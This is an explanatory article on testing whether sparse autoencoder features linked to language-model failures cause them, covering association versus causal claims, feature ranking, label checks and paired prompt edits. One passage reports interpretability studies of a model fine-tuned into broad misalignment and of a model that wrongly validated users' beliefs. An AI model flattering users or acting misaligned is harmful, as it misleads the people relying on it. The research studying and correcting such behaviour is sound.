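# Testing whether sparse autoencoder features linked to failures cause them

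## What a feature is and what it means for one to cause failures

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few components, called *features*, from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Many features match something a person can recognise in the text, such as Arabic script, references to the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in computer code.

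An SAE gives a more or less readable inventory of what is active inside a model on each input, so people also use it to look for the reasons why models fail. They run a model on a set of prompts and look for features that are more active on the ones it answers incorrectly. This shows that a feature is correlated with the failures, but it takes experiments to find out whether the feature, or the kind of text it picks out, helps produce them.

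### From text to features

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model reads these vectors and adds something to them. The running total for each token, called the *residual stream*, gathers information about the token and its context until the model uses it to compute the next word. The vectors computed along the way are the model's *activations*. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) compares them to the firing of neurons in a brain, since anyone with access to the model can record them at every layer and position, but nobody can read them like sentences. One difficulty is that a single number in a vector usually helps encode many unrelated things.

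An SAE addresses this by changing the units. Let x be the activation vector of one token at one layer. The encoder, the first half of the SAE, computes a value for each feature i:

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + c_i)

Here w_i and c_i are numbers learned in training, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. A feature is thus either silent on a token or active with some positive strength. The decoder, the second half, holds a direction d_i for each feature, a vector as long as x, and adds the directions up in proportion to the activations:

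x̂ = b + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + …

where b is a learned constant vector. Training lowers the squared distance between x and the reconstruction x̂, and at the same time penalises the total activation, so that most features stay at zero on any given token. (Some SAEs drop the penalty and simply keep the largest few activations.) With the penalised version Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

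The rest is the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, and it matters as soon as someone wants to experiment. Suppose an experimenter sets one feature to zero and hands the model the edited reconstruction in place of x. The model then loses the feature and e together, and if it starts to fail more or less often there is no telling which loss was responsible. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the edit that avoids this. For a single feature with new value v it comes to

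x′ = x + (v − f_i(x)) d_i

which leaves the error where it was. If v equals the old value, x comes back unchanged. Any such edit also needs a stated *site*, the layer and token positions at which the experimenter reads or changes the feature.

Training gives features numbers but no names. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe the usual way of naming them in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. A language model reads some texts on which the feature is strongly active and others on which it is weakly active, then writes a short description, or *label*, of what the first group has in common. To score the label, a language model marks whether the described concept appears in further texts, and the researcher checks how well these marks agree with the feature's actual activations.

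A label with a high score predicts where the feature is active, at least on texts like those in the check, but it can still be the wrong description. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took features that were more active on reasoning than on other text and inserted a few associated tokens into passages that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the features. A feature labelled "step-by-step reasoning" may therefore be responding to a few words that often appear in such reasoning. It helps to distinguish the *property*, which is the characteristic of the input text that the label describes, from the feature, which is an entry in a dictionary.

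### From a feature to a hypothesis about failures

Connecting features with failures requires a fixed set of prompts, a grader that marks each answer as a pass or a failure, and a rule for when a feature counts as firing on a whole prompt. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, count a feature as firing if it is active on at least one token. Their tool can then sort the features by the model's error rate on the texts where each one fires, so nobody has to guess beforehand which kinds of text the model gets wrong. Peng and colleagues think SAEs are useful for this kind of search, since simpler methods often do better when the concept is already known.

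*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives a small real example. GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Paul went to the park, Paul gave a book to" with the right name, here Anna, and it failed on 61 of 300 trials. One feature's mean activation was about 56 times higher on the failed trials than on the others. But the failures were concentrated in one group of 45 prompts, where the model failed 93.3% of the time, compared with 7.5% on the rest. Anything else that set those 45 prompts apart would track failure about as well as the feature does. The SAE also did not improve prediction. A classifier on the raw activations scored 0.929 at separating failures from successes, and one on the top 100 features scored 0.927, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The SAE did provide a named feature that could be tested as a cause.

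In an invented example, a company runs a model on 1,000 customer requests, and one feature has the label "legal wording".

| | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 400 | 95 | 23.75% |
| Feature silent | 600 | 55 | 9.2% |

The gap is 14.6 percentage points, but the table does not yet support either of two different claims about what causes the failures. Someone at the company concludes that legal wording makes the model fail, and someone else says that the legal-wording feature causes the failures.

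### Three claims

What the table does support is the *association claim*. Writing F for failure, it compares two groups of prompts as they happened to come in:

P(F | feature fires) > P(F | feature silent)

Counting is enough to establish this for the prompts at hand.

The *property claim* is about the text. Let T be 1 if a prompt has legal wording and 0 if it does not. The claim is that

P(F | do(T = 1)) − P(F | do(T = 0)) > 0

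The do( ) notation, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that the experimenter sets the value, whereas an ordinary condition only selects cases that already have it. In practice, the experimenter words each request once in legal language and once in plain language, then compares the two failure rates.

The *feature claim* is about the model's computation: the model uses the feature to produce the failure. Now the text stays exactly as it was and only the activations change:

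P(F | do(f_i = v)) − P(F | do(f_i = 0)) > 0

where v is a value from the feature's natural range, the values it takes on ordinary, unedited inputs.

None of these claims implies the next. The wording may well cause the failures by a route that bypasses the feature, which then only registers that legal text is present. Or the model may depend on the feature but the label may be wrong, in which case rewording the requests could leave the failure rate unchanged. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the same distinction using a model that refuses some requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, that shows only that refusal can be decoded from that layer. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and refusal. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses,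 that shows that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that it is *the* refusal mechanism. They compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for each, and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supported.

The inequality is only a minimum requirement for the feature claim, because the claim contains the word "uses". Lamsiyah and colleagues show why with a toy calculation that adapts an argument by Makelov and colleagues. A model's activation has three numbers, and its output is the sum of the second and third. Prompt A gives (2, 0, 1), with an output of 1, and prompt B gives (0, 0, 0), with an output of 0. The natural difference in output comes entirely from the third number, since the output ignores the first and the second is zero on both prompts. Copying A's value into B along the direction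 (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes B to (1, 1, 0) and raises its output to 1. This looks as if the experimenter had found the mechanism, but the third number has not changed. The edit moved a signal from the first number, which the output ignores, into the second, which is normally idle. A successful edit therefore doesn't rule out this possibility, though the calculation does not show that trained SAEs commonly behave this way.

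### Necessity and sufficiency

Removing a feature where the model fails tests whether the feature is necessary for the failure, and adding it where the model succeeds tests whether it is sufficient. Under the strict definitions, given for instance in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a component is necessary if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs with only that component active. Hardly any feature would meet these all-or-nothing definitions, so it makes more sense to measure how much removing the feature lowers the failure rate on prompts where it fires, and how much adding it raises the rate on prompts where it doesn't.

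Removing a feature and adding it can give opposite answers about whether it causes a failure. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to copying activations from one run into another, explain this with logic gates, and the same reasoning applies to failures. Suppose the model fails only when the legal-wording feature and a second feature, say for long lists of conditions, are both active. Removing either one ends the failure, so each looks necessary, but adding one to a prompt that lacks both does nothing, so neither looks sufficient. Now suppose that either feature is enough by itself. Adding one causes the failure, but where both are active, removing one changes nothing, so an experimenter who only removes features one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that the usual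 methods systematically miss such redundant causes.

Munigety found a similar result in GPT-2 small on the same name-completion task, though for features behind right answers instead of wrong ones. Removing a single name feature weakened the model's preference for that name by about 0.7 logits (the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities), from a baseline of roughly 3.7, and had little effect on other prompts. Yet the model still answered 98.4% of prompts correctly with fifteen such features removed at once. So a feature can contribute to a failure even if removing it leaves the failure rate unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that ablation, which means removing a feature's contribution, suggests necessity on a particular distribution of inputs, and that steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction, suggests sufficiency in a particular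 context.

Necessity and sufficiency also have exact probabilistic versions, but how tightly the data bound them depends on whether there is a *confounder*, something that occurs with the feature and itself affects failure. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the chance that an effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. In the example, this is the share of the 95 failures with the feature that would have been passes if it had not fired. The probability of sufficiency is the share of the 545 passes without the feature that would have been failures if it had fired. If there is no confounding, the probability of necessity is at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the ratio of the two failure rates. Here RR is about 2.6 and the bound is 0.61, so at least 58 or so of the 95 failures would not have occurred without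 the feature. The corresponding lower bound on the probability of sufficiency is 0.16. If confounding is possible, the same table is consistent with any value from 0 to 1 for either probability.

Medical researchers cannot observe the same patient both with and without an exposure, but an experimenter can run the same prompt through a language model with and without a feature and compare the answers. The result still depends on how the experimenter silences the feature and on what else stays fixed.

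### What could lie behind the gap

Chance is not a good explanation of the 14.6 points. If the prompts are independent of one another, the gap is about six standard errors wide. (It may well be an overestimate, if someone picked the feature out of thousands because its gap was large.) That leaves at least these:

- Legal wording makes the model fail, and it does so through the feature.
- Legal wording makes the model fail by some other route, and the feature only registers the wording.
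- The label is too broad. The feature fires on a few words such as "hereinafter" or "shall", and the trouble lies with those.
- Requests in legal wording differ in other ways. They may be longer, or ask harder questions.
- Another feature tends to fire on the same prompts, and the model uses that one.
- The grader is stricter with answers to legal requests, so the model does no worse on them and only its marks do.
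- The site includes tokens that the model itself wrote. The failure then comes first, and the feature responds to the faulty answer.

Several of these can be true at once, each explaining part of the gap. The order of work depends on what each would require. The first step is to choose a candidate feature, using a ranking that may or may not favour causes, and to check its label and site. Editing the prompts then tests the claim about the text property, and ablating and steering the feature test the claim about the feature. The next step is to examine the words and features that occur together with the candidate, which also explains the legal-wording gap. It makes sense to combine the results and ask whether the text property acts through the feature only after these steps.

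## Choosing candidate features and checking their labels

Even a dictionary of 24,576 features, which is small by current standards, has too many entries to test each one with prompt edits and ablations, so researchers first need a ranking to shorten the list. Most rankings use only activations and grades. They take little compute but can't distinguish features that cause failures from those that only correlate with them. Attribution also uses the model's gradients and is better at finding features that matter, but it relies on an approximation that becomes inaccurate for large changes. Whichever ranking is used, each candidate's label needs a separate check, because the label determines which property the prompt edits will vary.

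### Ranking by activation

The most common score is Cohen's d, the difference in a feature's mean activation between failed and passed prompts, in units of its spread. Since d_i already stands for a feature's direction, call the score D_i:

D_i = (mean of f_i on failures − mean of f_i on passes) / s_i

Here s_i is the pooled standard deviation within the two groups. By convention, a D_i of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the legal-wording feature in the invented example is either on or off, and is on for 63.3% of the failures and 35.9% of the passes, then s_i is 0.48 and D_i is 0.57.

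Whether 0.57 is impressive depends on how many features someone looked through to find it. With 61 failures and 239 passes, as in the GPT-2 study of name completion, the score of a feature that has nothing to do with failure varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.14. The largest of 24,576 such scores would be around 0.6. (This treats the features as independent and roughly normal, which sparse features are not, so it is only a rough guide.)

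In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, 146 features remained significant after a correction for all 24,576 comparisons, and the top one had a score of 2.93. Its label was about cryptographic keys, although no prompt mentioned encryption. GPT-2 nearly always failed on the 45 prompts in which somebody hands over "the keys", and the feature fired on those prompts and almost no others. The next nine features scored between 2.66 and 2.90, so there was little reason to prefer the first to the tenth based on rank. When the researchers regenerated the prompts with five random seeds, the "keys" prompts had a failure rate of at least 75% every time, but this feature ranked first in only one of the five runs.

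Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, rank features by how well the model performs where they are active. For a prompt p, let s_i(p) be the feature's activation averaged over the tokens, and let r(p) be the model's result, from 0 for wrong to 1 for right. The score is

S_i = Σ_p r(p) s_i(p) / Σ_p s_i(p)

A feature's score is the model's average result, with each prompt weighted by the feature's activation on it. A low score marks a possible weakness. If the legal-wording feature is equally active on all 400 of its prompts, its score is 305/400, or 0.76, compared with the model's average of 0.85 on all 1,000 prompts. With several benchmarks, Bohacek and colleagues compute the score on each one and average the scores from those where the feature activates.

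They tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with ten benchmarks. The worst-scoring features had labels about palindrome-checking code, cooking times and polite refusals, among other things. Earlier work had reported weaknesses of this sort, which they count in the method's favour. That is somewhat encouraging, but the dictionary has more than 45,000 features, and anyone who reads a long list of low scorers will probably recognise a few. When they repeated the analysis 100 times, leaving out a random 20% of the examples each time, the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.014, but a score that reflects a confounder would be just as stable. Removing the 100 examples most strongly associated with the best-scoring features lowered the median score by 0.6%, and removing those associated with the worst-scoring features raised it by 1.3%. Both changes would be expected whatever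 the features mean, because an average falls when good results are removed and rises when bad ones are.

None of these checks changed a feature or a prompt, so they don't test causation. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge a "hard-question confound", in which a feature may score low because it fires on the hardest questions. Averaging over benchmarks can make this worse, because a feature that fires only in one difficult benchmark gets that benchmark's low pass rate even if it is unrelated to failure within that benchmark. Subtracting each benchmark's average result first would fix the problem that averaging adds, and some selection methods also adjust for other properties of the prompts.

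More data of the same kind will not solve the underlying problem. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a small example in which a model holds two numbers that are equal on every natural prompt, and its output depends only on the second. Both numbers predict the output perfectly, so a ranking by activations cannot separate them, but changing the first does not affect the output. The paper also proves a more general result. Suppose an edit moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary across the observed prompts. Without further assumptions about the model, no statistic of the observed activations and outputs determines the size or even the sign of the edit's effect.

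### Ranking by attribution

Researchers with access to a model's weights can use gradients to calculate how it responds to small changes, instead of inferring this from natural prompts. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), from OpenAI, uses this method to rank features. Its score approximates the effect of ablating a feature without running the ablation.

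Take a prompt and a completion C that shows the failure. Let L be the log-loss of C, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to C after this prompt. Let a_t be the activation vector at prompt token t in some middle layer, and let the direction d_i have length 1. The product a_t · d_i then measures how far the activation extends along the feature's direction. Now put this component back to its average value ā · d_i over a large set of prompts. If the feature was helping to produce C, then C becomes less likely and the loss rises by

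ΔL = L(with ā · d_i in place of a_t · d_i) − L(unchanged)

Computing this exactly takes a separate run of the model for every feature, which is too expensive for an SAE with two million of them. However, the replacement is just a step along a known direction. It adds the vector −((a_t − ā) · d_i) d_i to a_t. For a small step δ, calculus gives L(a_t + δ) ≈ L(a_t) + g_t · δ, where g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to a_t. Substituting the step for δ gives the attribution:

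ΔL ≈ −(g_t · d_i) ((a_t − ā) · d_i)

A single backward pass, the computation also used in training, gives g_t for every token. Each feature then requires only two dot products. The attribution is large and positive if moving further along d_i would make C more likely and the activation's component along d_i is already larger than usual. For example, if g_t · d_i is −0.05 and the component is 4 above its average, returning it to the average is predicted to raise the loss by 0.2, which makes C about 18% less likely.

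Dupre la Tour and Mossing average this over the tokens of the prompt. Much of what makes C likely has nothing to do with the failure, such as its grammar and topic, so they also sample a completion C′ without the failure from the same prompt and subtract its attribution. The activations on the prompt are the same in both cases, since the model computes them before it writes anything. Only the gradients differ, and the score for a pair becomes

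A_i = average over t of −((g_t − g′_t) · d_i) ((a_t − ā) · d_i)

This estimates how much the feature favours C over C′. The last step is to average over many pairs and sort.

The formula uses the component a_t · d_i and ignores the encoder, so a feature can get a score from tokens where its SAE activation is zero. To predict the effect of changing the feature's activation from f_i(x) to v, the second factor should be f_i(x) − v. In either form, the approximation is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant over the whole step. If the loss is flat at the starting point and steep further along, the attribution will be close to zero even though the actual ablation has a large effect.

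OpenAI's first case study used a model that had been fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and had then become misaligned on other subjects. The researchers collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions, each pair sharing a prompt. The second study used 148 pairs and a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it should not have. In both studies, the researchers selected the top 100 features by attribution and, for comparison, the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate, aligned one. They then steered with each feature, away from the behaviour in the misaligned model or toward it in the aligned one, and graded the new completions. In both studies, more features from the attribution list than from the comparison list changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger.

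The same feature ranked first by attribution in both studies. It also had the strongest steering effect on both lists, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature because steering with it made the model aggressive and inflammatory, but the texts that activate it most are long political arguments. Someone with only a label based on those texts might have tested the feature by adding politics to the prompts.

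This is good evidence that attribution can find features that can change behaviour. It is less direct evidence against Cohen's d, because the activation list compared two models, whereas Cohen's d compares failed and passed prompts within one model. Steering also shows only what adding or subtracting a direction can do, whereas Dupre la Tour and Mossing want attribution to find the features that produced a given completion. Ablating those features on the original prompts would test that more closely.

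Guo and colleagues compared six rules for selecting features within single models. For each of 28 combinations of model and task, they used each rule to select up to ten features on one part of the prompts, set those features to zero on the rest, and measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct answer. Features chosen by attribution had a larger effect than those chosen by correlation in all 28 cases, and a larger effect than those chosen by difference in means in 24 cases. The second result is less secure because it no longer holds after correcting for the number of rules compared. The test also favored attribution, because attribution selects features by the predicted effect of the same ablation used in the test.

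In the same study, the approximation became less accurate as the steering steps grew. With small steps, attribution picked the feature with the largest steering response from a short list of candidates in all 28 cases. It was right in 16 cases when the steps were as large as the feature's maximum activation, and in 5 when they were five times that size. Random guessing would be right in about 3.

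Changing a feature may also affect the output without reducing failures. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for features behind the wrong answers that two of Google's Gemma 3 models gave on eight multiple-choice datasets. They scored features with a simpler form of attribution, multiplying each feature's activation by how much its direction favours the correct answer letter over the strongest wrong one. Changing the selected features in the question and answer options shifted the model's preference more than changing random active features did. But the model's answers rarely changed, and the direction of the effect depended on the prompt template and the order of the options.

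On this evidence, it makes sense to rank features by attribution if gradients are available, and then to check that each candidate also fires on a good share of the failures, because a feature with high attribution on only three prompts cannot explain 95 failures.

### Reading features on the prompt

Each of these scores depends on which tokens it includes. A left-to-right model computes its activations on the prompt before it writes any of the answer, so a failure in the answer cannot have caused them. The failure can, however, cause activations on the answer's tokens. For example, if a model starts repeating itself, the repetition will activate features for repetition, and these will separate failures from passes extremely well.

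*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) reports results for alarms that monitor a model's answer as it is being written. An alarm based on the length limit scored 0.999 at telling failed responses from the rest, but zero at catching failures early. An alarm for repeated phrases scored 0.997 at telling them apart and 0.296 at catching them early. A feature read on the answer can likewise have a very large Cohen's d because it detects a failure that is already under way.

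Reading only the prompt still preserves some signal. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (2025) predicted errors on five benchmarks using only the probabilities that a model gave to the words of the prompt. Some failures develop later, as when a long calculation goes wrong halfway. For these, the site can include the model's own tokens up to a point before the first error, provided someone marks that point without looking at the feature.

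A feature's score also depends on which prompt tokens it covers. The GPT-2 study averaged each feature over the last three tokens. In a sentence that ends "gave the keys to", those are "the keys to", so the score included the feature's activation on the object word itself. Nourbakhsh and colleagues instead keep separate readings for the final token, the question and the options. Taking the maximum over all tokens detects a feature that fires on one word, but the maximum also tends to rise with prompt length, so long prompts will look different from short ones. A mean over all tokens avoids this but dilutes the activation on that one word.

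### Does the feature respond to the labelled property?

A label can fail because the feature fires on text that lacks the labeled property, or because it doesn't fire on text that has it. A language model had rated the cryptographic-keys label 96 out of 100, but on these prompts the label failed in the first way.

Ma and colleagues designed their test of supposed reasoning features around both kinds of error. They began with a ranking like the one described above, using 1,000 passages of worked reasoning and 1,000 of ordinary web text in each setting. They cut the passages to 64 tokens, recorded each feature's maximum activation, and kept the 100 features with the highest Cohen's d. These features had an average score between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main settings, so they separated the two kinds of text fairly well.

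For each candidate they then found the tokens on which it was most active in the reasoning passages. They inserted three of these into ordinary text, or two short word pairs, or one sequence of three tokens. With 500 passages that had the insertion and 500 that did not, they computed Cohen's d again, this time for the effect of inserting the tokens. They tried eight ways of inserting and classified each feature by the strongest effect:

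| Effect of the inserted tokens | Class |
|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | Token-driven |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Partially token-driven |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Weakly token-driven |
| Below 0.2, or not significant | Context-dependent |

The first three classes together contain 45% to 90% of the candidates in the 14 main combinations of model, layer and dataset. They contain 43% to 96% in the other eight combinations, which add further models and two other ranking scores. These totals include weak effects, and picking the best of eight insertions raises them. The strictest class alone contains 23% to 66% of the candidates in the main combinations, but only 1% or 2% for Gemma 2 2B.

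The activations themselves are also worth checking, because inserted tokens can account for much of a feature's activity without accounting for all of it. In one setting, inserting a few tokens into ordinary text raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 measured on reasoning text. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text.

For the context-dependent features, Ma and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, write counterexamples. They gave it the feature's top tokens and some passages with the activation marked on each token. The model proposed a pattern the feature might detect and wrote two kinds of text. The first fitted the pattern but contained no reasoning, and it counted if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the reasoning passages. The second paraphrased a strongly activating passage, keeping the reasoning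 but changing the wording, and it counted if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. The model had up to ten rounds to produce three of each.

One feature fired on passages such as a problem about dividing 17 candies between two children. It also fired on bookshelf instructions that began "I first need to determine which board is the bottom piece", but not on a version of the candy problem without the first person. Its proposed description was first-person planning with words like "need" and "should". None of the 248 features examined in the main settings met the criteria for a reasoning feature.

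That result depends on strict criteria. Working out which board goes at the bottom arguably takes a little reasoning, and the same language model wrote the counterexamples and made the final judgment. Ma and colleagues also allow that reasoning may be spread over many features. These caveats don't easily account for the paraphrases, though. If a feature stops activating when the same reasoning is reworded, "reasoning" is the wrong label for it.

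They offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose that every passage of reasoning shares one cue, such as the word "wait", while the rest of the reasoning varies in many ways from passage to passage. In the model's activations the cue then lies along a single direction and the rest is spread over k − 1 others. The sparsity penalty subtracts a fixed amount from every feature and sets to zero whatever is smaller than that. The cue is large in one place and survives. The rest is small everywhere and mostly disappears. The theorem states that the expected squared size of what remains is at most

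b² √(2/π) e^(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

where b is the overall size of the varying part and λ the strength of the penalty. With b = 1, λ = 0.5 and 100 directions, at most 1.4% of the squared size remains, whereas a cue of size 1 keeps three quarters of its size. The calculation assumes a perfect dictionary with directions at right angles and does not describe how real SAEs train. It does make it plausible that a feature associated with some complicated kind of failure will turn out to detect a stock phrase.

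A feature's failure to fire on text that has the property is easier to overlook, because people usually judge a feature by the texts on which it fires. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how common such failures are. They showed a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and recorded the share on which the feature fired, which they call the feature's sensitivity. In a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features they tested had interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human raters also compared the new texts that failed to activate a feature with real texts that activate it, and judged 79% of the new texts indistinguishable from the real ones. The figure for additional real texts was 83%.

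So most features with good labels pass, and about 6% do badly. The 6% is probably an underestimate, since Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that needed a long context. Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000.

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain part of this for SAEs that keep only the k most active features on each token. They define sensitivity as the probability that a feature which fires on a text still fires on a paraphrase of it. In SAEs for GPT-2, raising k from 32 to 128 lowered sensitivity from 0.645 to 0.497 for rare features, while dictionary size made little difference. Rare features often rank barely inside the top k, so a slight change of wording can let another feature displace them. Features closest to the cutoff dropped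 out 94% of the time, and those furthest from it 0.6%. Recording the feature's score before the cutoff is therefore also worthwhile with this type of SAE.

Low sensitivity distorts the comparison of failure rates. Suppose the legal-wording feature fires on only 80% of requests with legal wording, and the requests it misses fail as often as those it catches. The 400 prompts where it fires are then part of a total of 500 legal requests, and the other 100 are counted in the "silent" group. Moving those 100 into the group where the feature fires raises the gap from 14.6 points to 17.5. If the feature misses mainly the easy requests, moving them shrinks the gap instead.

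Tian and colleagues deliberately leave labels out of their method, so that a bad label cannot make a feature look insensitive. To test a label, it helps to write one set of texts from the label and another modelled on the feature's examples. If the feature fires only on the second set, the label is wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labelled as web development instructions that did not fire at all on text written to fit that label. It responded to the programming language Dart. Another feature had a label about third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. If the feature fires on neither set, it covers only part of the property, and a new label will not fix that.

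To check the label on the legal-wording feature, a tester would add "shall" and "hereinafter" to plain requests, and rewrite legal requests to remove those words but keep the same formal conditions. The tester would also count how often the feature fires on, say, 50 requests with legal wording and 50 without from the company's own traffic, because a label that holds on web text may not hold there. A person who cannot see the activations would judge which requests have legal wording. If the feature turns out to follow the word "shall" rather than legal wording in general, the property to test is the presence of that word.

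### Writing the hypothesis down

By this point the researcher has chosen a feature, a layer, a set of tokens and perhaps a new label, all after seeing the data. Each choice is an opportunity to make the association look better than it is. Before the first edit or ablation it is therefore worth fixing the following in writing:

| Item | Entry for the legal-wording example |
|---|---|
| Feature | Its number in a named SAE, and its rank among the candidates |
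| Site | One layer; all tokens of the customer's request and none of the answer; maximum over tokens |
| Property | Formal legal drafting, with two examples that qualify and two near misses that do not |
| Grader | A fixed model with a fixed rubric, checked by hand on 100 answers |
| Prompt population | English-language requests from one quarter, one per customer |
| Expected direction and size | Plain wording lowers the failure rate on legal requests by at least 5 points; so does setting the feature to zero |
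| Confirmation set | 1,000 further requests that nobody has used for ranking, labelling or tuning |

The property and the feature each need their own prediction. The expected size of the difference matters because, with enough prompts, even a half-point difference becomes statistically significant, though it would not explain a gap of 14.6 points. If there are ten candidates, all ten belong in the document, because with ten unrelated features and a 5% threshold for each, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

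Nourbakhsh and colleagues show how to keep a confirmation set separate. They divided their questions into about 60% for discovery, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They selected features using only the discovery and validation questions, and ran the interventions only on the test questions. They split the original questions before producing versions with different templates and answer orders, so a feature chosen on one version of a question could not be confirmed on another version of it.

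The first step with the confirmation set is to count failures again, both when the feature fires and when it is silent. The gap between the two counts will probably be smaller than before. If it has disappeared, there is no association left to explain, and it is better to use the prompt edits on the next candidate.

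## Editing prompts and comparing failure rates

To test the property claim, an experimenter writes a second version of each prompt that changes the property and as little else as possible, then runs the model on both versions. Both make the same request, so it no longer matters whether customers who use legal wording also ask harder questions. But an edit always changes more than the property, and most of the work goes into measuring how much those other changes affect the failure rate.

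### Writing and checking the pairs

Suppose a customer writes, "The Supplier shall refund all sums paid hereunder within 30 days of receipt of written notice. Does notice by email suffice?" To remove the legal wording, the experimenter might change this to "The supplier has to pay back everything paid under this contract within 30 days of getting written notice. Is an email enough?" To add legal wording, the experimenter rewrites a plain request in contract language.

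Removal and addition are both worth testing because they measure different effects. Removal shows how many failures on requests with legal wording would disappear if customers wrote plainly, and addition shows how many plain requests would start to fail in legal wording. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), who study in *RATE* how properties of a text affect a reward model's score, see no reason to expect the two effects to be equal. If 400 requests have legal wording and 600 don't, and removal lowers the failure rate by 10 percentage points on the first group while addition raises it by 4 on the second, the average effect across all requests is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4 points. The 10-point effect is the relevant figure for explaining failures that have already happened.

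Before anyone runs the model, a person who doesn't know which version is the original should check the texts. This checker first sees the versions one at a time, in random order, and marks whether each meets the written definition of legal wording. The checker then sees each pair side by side and marks whether both versions ask for the same thing and have the same correct answer. In the example, leaving out the word "written" would make the sentence plainer but change the answer.

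Difficulty is hard to hold fixed because the wording may itself make a request difficult. If the model gets the refund terms wrong because it misreads "hereunder", the error is an effect of legal wording and the pair is still a valid comparison. If the editor has also rewritten three nested conditions as a list, the plain version is an easier task because part of the reasoning is already done. The checker can compare the number of conditions and inference steps in the two versions.

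Reber and colleagues find that reading the texts works well for confirming that the intended property changed, but less well for catching unintended changes in grammar or tone. A program can count some of these in both versions, such as tokens, sentence lengths and spelling errors. The grader also needs attention. If it sees the legal request next to one answer and the plain request next to the other, it may apply different standards, so it should see the same version of the request with both. (An answer to a legal request may still sound legal, which is harder to fix.)

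The experimenter then measures the feature's activation on both versions, at the site fixed in advance. The activation should be within the range seen on natural legal requests for the legal version, and at or near zero for the plain version. If the property changed but the activation did not, the label is probably wrong, as with the reasoning features that a few inserted tokens could activate. The experimenter can still use the pairs to test the claim about the text, but they no longer help explain why this feature is associated with failure.

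For the property claim, every pair that passed the blind check should stay in the analysis, including pairs where the feature's activation didn't change. Dropping those pairs would leave only prompts whose wording the feature responds to, and these may fail more or less often than the others.

### Templates, hand edits and rewrites by a model

The simplest pairs come from a template, a fixed text with a slot. The name-completion prompts for GPT-2 are built this way, so replacing "keys" with another object in the 45 prompts about keys would change only one word. The result may hold only for that template, though, and changing one word can change more than one property. Replacing "keys" with "book", for example, changes the object and also makes the noun singular.

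People can edit natural text with more judgement. Reber and colleagues cite a benchmark by Abraham and colleagues in which people rewrote restaurant reviews to change the opinion of one aspect, such as the ambiance. Editing by hand is slow, and an editor who knows the hypothesis may unintentionally make the plain versions clearer than they need to be.

Language models make large numbers of rewrites affordable. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. But models also make corrections that weren't requested. GPT-4o nearly always fixed typos, even though it was instructed to change only one property.

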